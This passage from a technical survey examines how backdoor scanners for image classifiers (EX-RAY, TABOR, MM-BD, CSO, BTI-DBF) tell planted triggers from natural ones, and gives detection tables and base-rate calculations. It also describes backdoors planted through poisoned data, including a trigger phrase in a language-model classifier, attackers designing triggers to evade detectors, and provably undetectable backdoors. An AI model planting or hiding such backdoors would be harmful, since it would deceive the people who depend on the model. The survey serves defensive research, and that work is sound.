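3. Measure how much the masks overlap, taking the smaller of the two values at each neuron. The trigger is natural if sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β·min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)), where β is normally 0.8.
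4. If the overlap is too small, exchange the masks. Use M₁ to swap values between victim pictures with and without the trigger, and M₂ to swap values between the two classes. The trigger still counts as natural if more than 80% of the pictures change class as intended, in both directions and for both masks.

If any trigger fails both tests, EX-RAY reports the model as poisoned.

Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 1), the overlap is 1.8. The smaller mask, M₂, also sums to 1.8, so the overlap is complete and the trigger is natural. If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.4), the overlap is 0.4, below the required 1.92, and the verdict depends on the exchange.

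The exchange is useful because two searches can select different neurons for the same feature. If two neurons both respond to a beak, one search may select the first and the other the second, leaving no overlap. In the round 2 polygon test, adding the exchange reduced the number of clean models flagged from 33 to 19, but also led to eight fewer detections.

Clean model #123 from round 2 has two blue octagonal signs that differ only in their central symbols. Its two masks had a lot in common, which identifies the trigger as natural. In poisoned model #7 from the same round, the planted trigger was a purple polygon, and the masks had little in common.

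### Why the swap must work in both directions

A trigger can make the network mistake one blue octagon for the other either by adding the target sign's symbol or by disrupting the victim sign's symbol so that the network no longer recognises it. The black patches that Reese and colleagues placed on traffic signs could cause errors without showing any feature of another sign, presumably by disrupting the original symbol.

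A one-way search looks only for the target's values that turn a victim picture into the target. For the octagons, it might select just the neurons that respond to the target's symbol. A natural trigger that spoils the victim's symbol would affect other neurons, so its mask would not match and EX-RAY would report it as planted. The reverse swap must turn the target sign into the victim sign, so the mask also includes the neurons for the victim's symbol.

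Liu and colleagues show this problem in a clean model from round 3. ABS had found a trigger that resembled the target sign's central symbol, but the two one-way masks shared only one neuron, while the two-way masks shared many.

### Simpler comparisons

A more obvious test would measure the distance between the network's internal values for triggered pictures and for real pictures of the target class. This distance should be smaller for a natural trigger than for a planted one. But it was larger for the natural trigger in clean model #123 (0.74) than for the planted trigger in poisoned model #7 (0.59).

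Another option is to compare only the most important neurons, as chosen by an attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the network's answer. With DeepLift, one such method, the distances were 0.21 for the clean model and 0.22 for the poisoned one. Liu and colleagues explain that attribution finds neurons important for recognising a class, while EX-RAY finds neurons important for telling two classes apart. For example, the colour blue may help a network recognise both octagons, but it can't help the network distinguish them.

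The table compares the methods as filters for ABS's results on models with polygon triggers. Integrated gradients and occlusion are two further attribution methods.

| Filter | Round 2: clean models flagged, of 552 | Round 2: poisoned models detected, of 276 | Round 4: clean models flagged, of 504 | Round 4: poisoned models detected, of 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between internal values | 93 | 188 | 137 | 73 |
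| Integrated gradients | 29 | 172 | 53 | 84 |
| DeepLift | 11 | 152 | 54 | 84 |
| Occlusion | 24 | 173 | 52 | 85 |
| One-way swap, victim to target | 19 | 157 | 82 | 107 |
| One-way swap, target to victim | 4 | 134 | 56 | 102 |
| EX-RAY | 19 | 198 | 53 | 105 |

EX-RAY has the best overall balance between avoiding false alarms and detecting backdoors. In round 2, DeepLift flagged fewer clean models than EX-RAY but missed 46 more backdoors. In round 4, the attribution methods flagged about as many clean models as EX-RAY but detected about 20 fewer poisoned ones.

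Swapping in both directions helps less consistently. In round 4, full EX-RAY produced fewer false alarms than the victim-to-target version, as expected from the argument for symmetry, but the target-to-victim version did almost as well as full EX-RAY. In round 2, full EX-RAY produced the same number of false alarms as the victim-to-target version but detected 41 more backdoors.

### What the filter removes and what it costs

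In the round 2 polygon test, EX-RAY reduced false alarms from 218 to 19 of 552 clean models, but it also reduced detections from 254 to 198 of 276 backdoored models. In round 4, false alarms fell from 355 to 53 of 504 and detections from 137 to 105 of 143. The table shows the false alarms and detections that remained after filtering in all the tests.

| Models | Clean models still flagged | ABS's false alarms removed | Poisoned models still detected | ABS's detections lost |
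|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 19 of 552 | 91% | 198 of 276 | 22% |
| Round 2, filter | 32 of 552 | 89% | 204 of 276 | 22% |
| Round 3, polygon | 46 of 504 | 78% | 200 of 252 | 15% |
| Round 3, filter | 39 of 504 | 88% | 149 of 252 | 30% |
| Round 4, polygon | 53 of 504 | 85% | 105 of 143 | 23% |
| Round 4, filter | 46 of 504 | 88% | 242 of 361 | 27% |
| ImageNet, patch | 0 of 17 | 100% | 7 of 7 | 0% |

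An alarm that remains after filtering is much more likely to be correct. In the round 2 polygon test, 54% of the models that ABS flagged were poisoned, compared with 91% of those still flagged after EX-RAY. In round 4 the share rose from 28% to 66%, so about a third of the remaining alarms were still false.

The number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78 in round 2 and from 6 to 38 in round 4, though Liu and colleagues call the loss of detections small. Someone whose model would be hard to replace might accept this to avoid discarding a good model over a false alarm. It is a poor trade for a user who fears a missed backdoor far more than a false alarm.

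The filter also improves the AUC, which a stricter cut-off on ABS's scores could not do. After the team tuned its settings on the training models, EX-RAY raised the AUC on the competition's hidden test sets from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4.

EX-RAY's benefit also depends on the scanner that supplies the triggers. With Neural Cleanse on round 2 models, EX-RAY cut the number of clean models flagged from 332 to 73 of 552, but the number of poisoned models detected also fell, from 180 to 127 of 252. With the SRI team's trained classifier, it cut false alarms from 17 to 9 of 158 and lost only one of 120 detections. EX-RAY can only remove alarms, so it can't catch a backdoor that the first scanner missed.

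EX-RAY adds a moderate amount of computation. ABS took an average of 337 seconds per TrojAI model to find an average of 8.5 triggers, and EX-RAY took another 95 seconds to check them.

### Allowing larger triggers

EX-RAY does not judge triggers by size, so a scanner that uses it can use a higher size limit. At the high limits described earlier, EX-RAY reduced the number of clean models flagged from 20 to 4 on CIFAR-10 and from 16 to 3 on ImageNet. The two scanners together still caught all five poisoned CIFAR-10 models and five of the six poisoned ImageNet models.

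In one of the CIFAR-10 attacks, a combination of a car and an airplane made the model predict "bird". The trigger that ABS recovered showed car parts such as wheels, which have little to do with birds, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. A trigger from a clean model, with "dog" as its target, contained many dog features, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

Composite attacks are hard to detect by searching for small triggers. Liu and colleagues repeated the test of these attacks on five datasets, with 20 clean and 20 poisoned models for each. ABS with EX-RAY classified 83–88% of the models correctly, compared with 58–70% for ABS alone at its best size limit. But EX-RAY still flagged between 3 and 6 of the 20 clean models in each dataset.

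### Planted triggers that use the target's real features

EX-RAY relies on planted triggers not sharing the target class's own features, which is not always true. In one poisoned TrojAI model, an important difference between the victim and target signs was whether the border was red or white. The planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so its features overlapped with this difference, and EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

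An attacker could also deliberately choose a trigger made of the target class's own features. Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion in general can work poorly when an attacker designs a trigger to be indistinguishable from benign patterns. Liu and colleagues found in their tests that attackers who knew how EX-RAY works could make it less reliable, though the strongest attacks had drawbacks that made them less useful.

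Some evidence suggests that ordinary planted triggers do not act like the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues found that triggered pictures resembled the target class's pictures inside the network less than those pictures resembled one another. But a triggered picture still shows the original object, so it would probably differ somewhat from the target class's pictures even if the trigger were natural.

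### Natural triggers that do not look like the target class

The opposite assumption, that natural triggers consist of the target's own features, can also fail. Liu and colleagues describe a clean TrojAI model with two signs that looked alike, even in their central symbols. Small, arbitrary changes could turn one sign into the other, so the trigger that ABS found need not have resembled any feature that separates them. EX-RAY failed to recognise this trigger as natural.

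A trigger's appearance does not reliably show which features it uses. Liu and colleagues searched clean and poisoned face-recognition models for triggers that would make them identify George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush. Both triggers looked like noise, but in the clean model, the neurons in the trigger's mask were among those that naturally separated the two men's faces. Many natural patches that look like random pixels may therefore use the target's own features.

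The patch that Tao and colleagues found for VGG16 is a harder case. It sends nearly 94% of ImageNet's validation pictures to one class, so a close resemblance between two classes cannot explain it. The patch would have to use something that separates its target from nearly all the other classes. Still, EX-RAY cleared all seven of the clean ImageNet models that ABS had flagged in the patch test, which is encouraging, though seven models is a small sample.

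*BaDExpert* (2023), which proposes a way to detect triggered pictures while a model is in use, offers evidence against the assumption that natural triggers are made of the target class's own features. The researchers took a clean CIFAR-10 model with a natural trigger and trained it further on clean pictures with wrong labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.2% to 44.8%, but the trigger's success rate fell only from 99.2% to 95.3%. If the trigger worked through the same features as ordinary recognition, one would expect the retraining to weaken it more. The trigger might still use those features if it activates them strongly enough to survive the retraining.

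Attempts to train triggers away give mixed evidence. Liu and colleagues trained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers a scanner had found. In the poisoned models, the average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean models, the size rose less, from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell more, by 2.8 points. This is consistent with natural triggers using features that the network needs and planted triggers using features it does not.

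Other training methods have removed natural triggers with less loss of accuracy. MOTH, described earlier, greatly enlarged them with less than 1% loss. *DECK* (2022) hardened 14 clean models from TrojAI's round 4 that the leading scanner had wrongly flagged. Afterwards the scanner flagged none of them, and their accuracy fell by only 0.10% on average. At least some natural triggers therefore seem to use features that a network can largely do without.

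Shortcuts cause another problem, because EX-RAY uses the user's clean pictures, not the original training data, to find what separates the classes. If a user gave EX-RAY ImageNet's validation pictures of cartons, which lack the Chinese watermark, M₁ would probably leave out the neurons that respond to Chinese characters, while a trigger made of such characters would add them to M₂. EX-RAY could then report the trigger as planted, even though the model learned it from untampered data. If the user's carton pictures had the watermark, the same trigger might pass as natural.

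## Searching away from a class's own features

EX-RAY evaluates triggers that a scanner has already found. Other methods change the search itself so it is less likely to return a natural trigger.

### Penalties for large and scattered triggers

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, made an early attempt. They searched one clean and one poisoned traffic-sign classifier in the same way as Neural Cleanse and looked at the triggers that came back. Many of the false alarms either covered much of the picture or consisted of scattered pixels, so TABOR penalises both. The penalty for scatter is proportional to

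s(m) = Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i,j+1})² + Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i+1,j})²

where m_{i,j} is the mask value in row i and column j. Only the edges of the trigger add to this sum. A solid 4-by-4 square away from the picture's border has 16 places where a masked pixel meets an unmasked one, so s is 16. Sixteen isolated pixels have four such places each, so s is 64, although both masks have a size of 16.

A compact natural patch avoids both penalties, as a planted square does. Guo and colleagues found such patches, about as dense and as small as planted triggers, covering part of the sign. They ruled these out by assuming that attackers put triggers in a corner of the picture, so a further penalty requires the model to recognise the picture when the trigger's area is blank. But natural triggers can be in corners too, as the TrojAI organisers' background patches were.

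TABOR correctly passed the two clean models in its own evaluation, one for traffic signs and one for ImageNet. In poisoned models, it usually reported some benign classes along with the real target. Later tests with more clean models gave conflicting results. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that it flagged 30% of clean models for CIFAR-10, 43% for German traffic signs, 57% for CIFAR-100 and 60% for TinyImageNet. These rates were lower than Neural Cleanse's on two of the datasets and higher on the other two. In *BAN*, neither scanner flagged any of 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. Chance can't explain such a large difference, so model training or scanner settings must matter a great deal.

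### The maximum-margin detector

MM-BD, the scanner by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, does not search for a trigger at all. The margin of class c is its score g_c, before the network converts scores into probabilities, minus the highest score of any other class. For each class, MM-BD looks for the picture with the largest margin:

max_x [g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)]

Here x can be any image, including one with no recognizable content. The search starts from 30 random images and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. MM-BD then tests whether the largest margin is an outlier, using the p-value described earlier.

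The target class should have an unusually large margin because the network overfits to the unvarying planted trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, where the score of class c is w_c·x. Suppose that every training picture ends up with a margin of at least τ for its label. Let x be a clean picture of the victim class v, and let x + b be the same picture with the trigger added and the label changed to t. Then

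w_v·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

w_t·(x + b) − w_v·(x + b) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities gives w_t·b − w_v·b ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the picture's margin for its real class and then create a margin of the same size for the target.

However, 2τ is only a minimum, and a clean class with strong features of its own may have a larger margin.

### Two sources of a class's score

Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MM-BD, try to remove this interference with class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO). They argue that in a poisoned model, the target class's score comes from both the planted trigger and the class's own features, while every other class's score comes only from its own features. If the search cannot use a class's own features, only the target class should still score high.

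They demonstrate this on the weighted-sum classifier from the section on comparing classes. Suppose there are four features, the last of which is a planted yellow square, and two of the classes have these weights:

- benign class: (0, 5, 0, 0)
- target class: (3, 0, 0, 4)

For inputs of length 1, both classes have the same highest score, 5, as in the earlier example. CSO allows only inputs at right angles to all the clean training pictures of the class under test. If the benign class's pictures contain only the second feature, the input cannot use it, and the class's score falls to 0. The target's input can still use the fourth feature if the target's clean pictures contain only the first. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) then gives the target a score of 4, making it the clear outlier.

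The general proof is just as short. It assumes that a clean class's weight vector is a sum of its own training pictures y_i, each multiplied by a number γ_i that is zero or positive:

w = Σ γ_i·y_i

An input orthogonal to every y_i scores zero on each term, so its total score is zero. The target's weight vector has an extra term from the poisoned pictures. Part of that term is orthogonal to every y_i unless the term is a combination of the class's clean pictures.

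This assumption can fail even in a linear classifier. Yang and colleagues say that it holds for multi-class versions of the perceptron and the linear support vector machine, but the usual multi-class perceptron also subtracts a misclassified picture from the weights of the class it was mistaken for. Training with cross-entropy similarly lowers a class's weights for features that appear in other classes' pictures. A clean class's weights therefore also contain information about the other classes, with a minus sign. If the benign class's weights were (0, 5, −2, 0), the search would allow the input (0, 0, −1, 0), which would still score 2 without using any of the class's own features.

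### The feature mask and the penalty

In a real network, the scanner has to find out which internal features belong to a class, and it has only a few clean pictures, usually ten per class. Like EX-RAY, CSO splits the network in two, here after the last convolutional layer. S_a turns a picture into a list of internal values, and S_b turns these into class scores. For each class k, CSO learns a mask v, with a number between 0 and 1 for every internal value, by minimising the average over the clean pictures of

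ℓ(S_b(v·S_a(x)), k) − ℓ(S_b((1 − v)·S_a(x)), k)

The first loss is small if the features the mask selects are enough to recognise the class, and the second is large if the remaining features are not enough.

CSO then penalises any candidate picture z whose internal values point in the same direction as the class's selected features:

C_t(z) = average over clean pictures x of class t of max(0, cos(S_a(z), v·S_a(x)))

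The cosine is 1 for two lists of values that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the class's selected features are (3, 4, 0), a candidate with values (6, 8, 0) has a penalty of 1, one with (3, 4, 5) has a penalty of about 0.71, and one with (0, 0, 5) has none. Negative cosines count as zero, because otherwise the search would favor the opposite of the class's features. When Yang and colleagues allowed negative values, MM-BD with CSO detected 70% of CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary planted patch, down from 96%.

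The penalty can be added to various scanners. With Neural Cleanse, the search for class t minimises

ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ₁·|m| + λ₂·C_t(x′)

where x′ is the stamped picture. The first two terms are the original ones. A trigger made of the target's own features now costs more, so the search has to find a different one, which will often be larger. With MM-BD, the search minimises

−[g_t(z) − max_{k≠t} g_k(z)] + λ·C_t(z)

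In both cases, the scanner then looks for an outlier as before, using the mask sizes or the margins without the penalty. Unlike the strict rule in the linear example, the penalty still lets the search use the class's own features if they improve the rest of the total enough to outweigh the penalty.

The mask may also select too many features, because its formula does not limit their number. *BAN* found the same weakness in an earlier method, whose mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192 on models poisoned with an ordinary patch trigger. CSO's masks do not seem to fill up completely, however. When Yang and colleagues replaced the separate mask for each class with one shared mask, detection of their most carefully planted patches fell from 70% to 36%. This change would have made almost no difference if every mask had been nearly full.

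### False alarms with and without the penalty

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models for each dataset and ten poisoned models for each attack, and scanned every model five times from different starting points. They made detection difficult by poisoning as few training images as possible while keeping the backdoor effective. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the right target class.

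The table shows their results for three scanners, including PT-RED, which searches for faint changes to the pixels. The detection rates are averages over the attacks with universal triggers (eight for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, seven for TinyImageNet).

| Pictures | Scanner | Clean scans flagged, without CSO | Clean scans flagged, with CSO | Backdoors detected, without CSO | Backdoors detected, with CSO |
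|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 28% | 30% | 55% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | PT-RED | 38% | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD | 14% | 4% | 72% | 85% |
| German traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 38% | 26% | 64% | 73% |
| German traffic signs | PT-RED | 58% | 34% | 60% | 70% |
| German traffic signs | MM-BD | 24% | 14% | 64% | 83% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | Neural Cleanse | 90% | 72% | 58% | 64% |
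| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | PT-RED | 0% | 0% | 43% | 61% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | MM-BD | 22% | 12% | 69% | 82% |

CSO improved detection in all nine rows and lowered the false-alarm rate in seven. EX-RAY, by contrast, cannot add detections. CSO helped even more with triggers planted for a single victim class, raising MM-BD's average detection rate across all such attacks on CIFAR-10 from 27% to 70%.

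The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on detection because each dataset had only ten clean models. For MM-BD on CIFAR-10, the fall from 14% to 4% is five fewer alarms in 50 scans, and a single model could account for all five. The researchers also tested MM-BD with CSO on poisoned vision transformers but gave no false-alarm rate for clean ones.

The false alarm rate also depends on the number of clean pictures. With one per class, MM-BD with CSO flagged 30% of clean CIFAR-10 scans, twice as many as MM-BD alone. The rate fell to 8% with five pictures and zero with a hundred. One picture shows only some of a class's features, so the penalty probably suppresses some classes much more than others and creates new outliers.

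Yang and colleagues also tested planted triggers built from the target class's own features, and MM-BD with CSO still detected at least 90% of them.

### Separating benign features without scanning every class

CSO takes its mask from earlier methods that try to separate a network's benign features from those of a backdoor. As Reese and colleagues describe, one such method, FeatureRE, assumes that the two kinds of features are at right angles and searches for triggers with that property.

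*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, a method that first learns one mask for the benign features of all classes together. It then trains a second network to alter pictures slightly, so that the benign features stay the same and all other features change as much as possible. If the model has a backdoor, the altered pictures should activate it. This avoids a separate search for every class.

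Xu, Huang and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to repair models, not to decide whether they need repair. It takes the class most often assigned to the altered pictures as the target, so it finds a target in clean models too. Yang and colleagues added a strict rule that raises an alarm only if all the altered pictures are assigned to the same class. With this rule, BTI-DBF still flagged clean models in 60% of scans on CIFAR-10 and all scans on traffic signs, though only 18% on TinyImageNet. So in many clean models, changing the supposedly non-benign features was enough to move every picture to one class.

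In *BAN*'s tests, a version of BTI-DBF with a limit on the mask flagged 9 of the 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. FeatureRE flagged 10 and UNICORN, another search in feature space, flagged 20. These methods detected elaborate planted triggers that Neural Cleanse missed, but Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on the clean models. Neither did *BAN*'s own scanner, which disturbs the network's weights, removes the benign features with a mask and checks whether the resulting errors favour one class.

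More recent image scanners change the search in other ways. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-generating diffusion model instead of searching through all possible pixel values. *CLIP-Inspector* maximises a margin, as MM-BD does, but for a faint pattern added to images from outside the classifier's subject. Its objective has no term that steers the search away from the target class's own features.

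### Can a clean model have triggers outside its classes' features?

CSO prevents false alarms only if natural triggers are made of the target class's own features. If a clean class has a small trigger made of other features, the penalty hardly affects that trigger. The triggers of other classes get larger, so this class stands out more than before.

Yang and colleagues' measurements support their premise for most planted triggers. At the last convolutional layer, ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from other classes had an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.39 to the target class's selected features. Adding the trigger slightly lowered the similarity for six of the eight attacks, so these triggers evidently change the model's prediction without making the picture's internal features more like the target class's. For the other two, the similarity more than doubled, to about 0.6. Yang and colleagues report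 no such measurements for the natural triggers in clean models that cause false alarms.

The way natural triggers look raises doubts about whether they work through the target class's features, but doesn't settle the question. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) notes that directly minimising the loss for a target class produces adversarial noise. A patch that looks like noise to a person can still activate the target's features inside the network, as EX-RAY's face-recognition example suggests. A patch may instead disrupt the victim class's features, and CSO would not discourage this because its penalty covers only similarity to the target.

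The method can also miss shortcuts, as EX-RAY can. If the scanner's clean pictures lack a shortcut such as the carton watermark, the search can use it without penalty.

Neural Cleanse's remaining false alarms also count against the premise. Even with CSO, it flagged 72% of the clean TinyImageNet scans and did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than without it. The triggers it found may still use the classes' own features, though, because the penalty may have been too weak or ten pictures too few. MM-BD's lower rates don't prove the premise, because MM-BD looks for outliers and passes a clean model if all its classes have similar margins left, even large ones.

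The premise that natural triggers resemble their class is easier to accept for text. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models used as classifiers. In a clean model that sorts film reviews, the words that pushed hardest towards "positive" included "loves" and "masterpiece", which are typical of the class. In a poisoned model with the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", a similar penalty moved "seriously" from 830th to second place among the suspected trigger words. But a search over single words in that model has only about 30,000 candidates, while an image search can set every pixel of a patch freely and so has far more chances to find a trigger that works without resembling the class.

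Researchers could test this premise directly with patches already known to work on clean image models. They could measure how closely pictures with these patches match the target's selected features, then search the same models again with the penalty. If the patches score low on similarity and the new search finds triggers just as small, the premise is wrong for those models.

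## What a detected small trigger shows

A scanner that finds a small trigger has found out something about how a model behaves. The claim that someone planted the trigger is about the model's history. Getting from one to the other takes at least four premises:

1. The trigger works on pictures that the search did not use.
2. A person would still see the original object, and the trigger does more than cover it up.
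3. Ordinary training seldom gives a model of this kind a trigger as small and reliable as this one.
4. Backdoors are common enough among such models for planting to be the likelier explanation.

The user can check the first premise with new pictures. That premise often fails when the scanner had only a few pictures, as in TrojAI's round 4. To check the second, the user can look at the triggered pictures and compare the trigger with a black patch of the same size in the same place.

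Natural triggers undermine the third premise. It is doubtful at best for patches on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, since a patch covering 0.9% of the picture controls a clean VGG16. It is more plausible for a reliable warping trigger, because Tao and colleagues found no natural equivalent. The fourth premise depends on who supplied the model and how often such suppliers, or the people they get data from, tamper with models or data, rather than on the trigger.

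Even if all four premises hold, they don't show who is to blame. A supplier may have trained the model in good faith on pictures that someone else had altered. The alteration may not have been an attack, because printing class numbers on pictures to make a dataset less useful, as described earlier, also teaches a network to respond to a stamped mark.

A poisoned model can have natural triggers too, so a scanner can correctly flag the model after finding a natural trigger instead of the attacker's. A user who then repairs the model against the natural trigger may leave the backdoor in place.

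### Exploitable, misled by its data, or tampered with

A small trigger can support three different conclusions about a model, and each needs different evidence.

The model is exploitable, regardless of its history, if the first two premises hold and an attacker could realistically apply the trigger. To do that, the attacker must be able to get the patch in front of the camera or into the file, and the patch must still work there.

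The model has learned a shortcut if the trigger corresponds to something that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The trigger alone can only suggest this. The carton watermark is a convincing case because researchers also found the characters in the training pictures. The junco patch is exploitable, but it is not evidence of a shortcut, because a junco's beak is a valid feature for identifying the bird.

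Concluding that someone tampered with the classifier requires all four premises, or direct evidence such as altered training pictures. Most scanners report this conclusion, although a small trigger supports it less than any of the others.

More than one of these conclusions can be true of the same trigger. The yellow square in the stop-sign attack is a planted trigger that anyone with a Post-it note can exploit, and it is also a shortcut in the altered data.

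### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the third and fourth premises. Let π be the share of models that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned models that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is

P(poisoned | flagged) = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π))

Suppose a user scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned and 990 are clean. In the round 2 polygon test by Liu and colleagues, ABS without any filter flagged 92% of poisoned models and 39.5% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 9 of the poisoned models and 391 of the clean ones, so a flagged model would have a 2.3% chance of being poisoned.

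With EX-RAY, which discards triggers that resemble the natural differences between two classes, the true and false positive rates fall to 72% and 3.4%. The scanner would then flag about 7 poisoned models and 34 clean ones. This is a large improvement, but a flagged model would still have only a 17% chance of being poisoned.

In the earlier test, where a third of the models were poisoned, 54% of alarms were correct without the filter and 91% with it. The scanner and its error rates are the same here, so the table shows how much the share of correct alarms depends on the share of poisoned models.

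| Share of models that are poisoned | Flagged model is poisoned, ABS alone | Flagged model is poisoned, ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |

Nobody knows what share of the models that people download or buy are backdoored. The 1% is only an illustration, and it may be far too high for a well-known model from its original publisher. A user with a specific reason to distrust a supplier could reasonably assume a much higher share.

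The error rates are also uncertain. EX-RAY's 3.4% comes from 19 false alarms among 552 clean models, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2% to 5%, and the 17% anywhere from about 12% to 25%. Different models or ABS settings could change the 17% much more, since the round 2 models recognise artificial traffic signs and Liu and colleagues set ABS to find many triggers.

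By the same calculation, a model that ABS doesn't flag has a 0.13% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%. If ABS flags a model and EX-RAY then clears it, the chance is 0.57%. That is still about four times the chance for a model ABS didn't flag, so clearance by EX-RAY doesn't fully cancel the alarm.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

Better error rates would raise these probabilities, but there is a limit to what inspection alone can show. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the training data or the attack, a planted feature is indistinguishable from one that was already in the data. The cat pictures with hats are one of their examples. In another, nobody has tampered with the data, yet adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". By most definitions, they say, this would count as a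 backdoor attack. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers pushed CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

The careless and the malicious collector of cat pictures produce identical datasets, so a detector has to give the same answer for both, and it is wrong about one of them. It can choose between the two answers only by assuming something about which datasets honest collectors or attackers produce. No detector can therefore work against every attack, but one can still work against the many attacks that leave data an honest collector would be unlikely to produce.

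Khaddaj and colleagues go on to identify the assumptions behind existing defences, and how each can fail:

- Some defences assume that poisoned pictures form a separate group inside the network. An attacker who knows this can design them to blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger has a certain size or shape, as trigger inversion usually does. The hats violate this.
- One recent defence assumes that poisoned pictures don't help the model with clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can get around it.
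- Defences that guarantee their result assume that clean data has useful features in more pictures than the attacker can alter. In real datasets, many useful features occur in only a few pictures.

### The strongest feature

Their own proposal is to assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. To measure its strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output on unseen pictures with the feature when exactly k training pictures have it. The output is a margin, which is high when the model confidently gives the label that the picture has in the dataset. The strength is the effect of one more such picture:

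s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Let p be the number of training pictures with the planted trigger, and let α be the fraction of the dataset used for each model, so a typical model sees αp of those pictures. The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in p pictures by at least a fixed amount δ.

If an attack succeeds, the model should respond reliably to the trigger with all p poisoned pictures, so g(p) is high, but not without them, so g(0) is low. The average gain per picture, (g(p) − g(0))/p, is therefore large, and the curve must be steep somewhere.

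This shows that the curve is steep somewhere, but not that it is steep at αp or steeper than every natural feature's curve. The difference mattered in one of eight experiments on CIFAR-10. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data, and checked how well estimated strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. The area under the ROC curve was at least 0.97 in seven experiments but only 0.61 in the other, where 5% of the pictures were poisoned. Half of the poisoned pictures were already enough to teach the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the area to 0.99. The researchers found the cause by looking at the poisoned pictures, which a real defender could not have identified beforehand.

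As a defence, the method removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the classifier. This raised accuracy on triggered pictures from as low as 11% to 83–85% in all eight experiments, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two or three points. But the method always removes a fixed share of the data, 10% in most experiments, so on an untouched dataset it would remove pictures with strong natural features. It can therefore clean a dataset already suspected of being poisoned, but it doesn't show whether the dataset is poisoned.

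All of this concerns the training set, while a scanner's user has a finished model. The impossibility argument also applies to the model, because the same data and the same training give the same model. It does not apply when an attacker edits the weights directly, because there may be no honest training run that would produce the edited model.

The proposed solution carries over much less well. Strength is how quickly a response grows as pictures are added to the training set, so measuring it requires retraining with different numbers of pictures. A finished model shows only the final response. A trigger that works 95% of the time may have come from 500 altered pictures or from a texture in 5,000 unaltered ones. A scanner could still assume that the strongest trigger in a model is the planted one, but clean models also have a strongest trigger, so this only helps decide which trigger to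 suspect first.

### What a silent scan leaves open

A scan that finds nothing doesn't show that a model has no backdoor either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some planted backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of their methods uses digital signatures to put a backdoor into any classifier. Without the secret key, someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

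Their stronger result holds even against a detector that has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains normally on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers used in training. The proof covers certain simple networks with a layer of random features, not the deep image classifiers that scanners usually inspect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no detector can find, however much computing power it has. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack this kind of protection.

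The 0.13% calculated above therefore applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the test. A scan that finds nothing does not change the probability of a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect.

### False alarm or vulnerability?

Researchers disagree about what to call a natural trigger that a scanner has found. Liu and colleagues compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are of little use if they constantly flag harmless files. On this view, a natural trigger is a false alarm that the scanner should filter out.

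The base-rate calculation is the best argument for Liu and colleagues' position. If tampering is rare, most of the models an unfiltered scanner flags will come from innocent suppliers, and users will learn to ignore it. But Liu and colleagues do not treat natural triggers as harmless. They propose that publishers release figures on how similar a model's classes are, so that people know which ones it easily confuses.

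Tao and colleagues regard natural triggers as vulnerabilities that need fixing, whatever their origin. Their attacker needs only a copy of the clean model and a few hundred pictures, not access to the training process. Besides the VGG16 patch, they found a trigger that made a clean DenseNet-161 classify every test picture of a cat as a bird. The trigger covers 6% of the picture, and a fixed function computes its position and pattern for each image.

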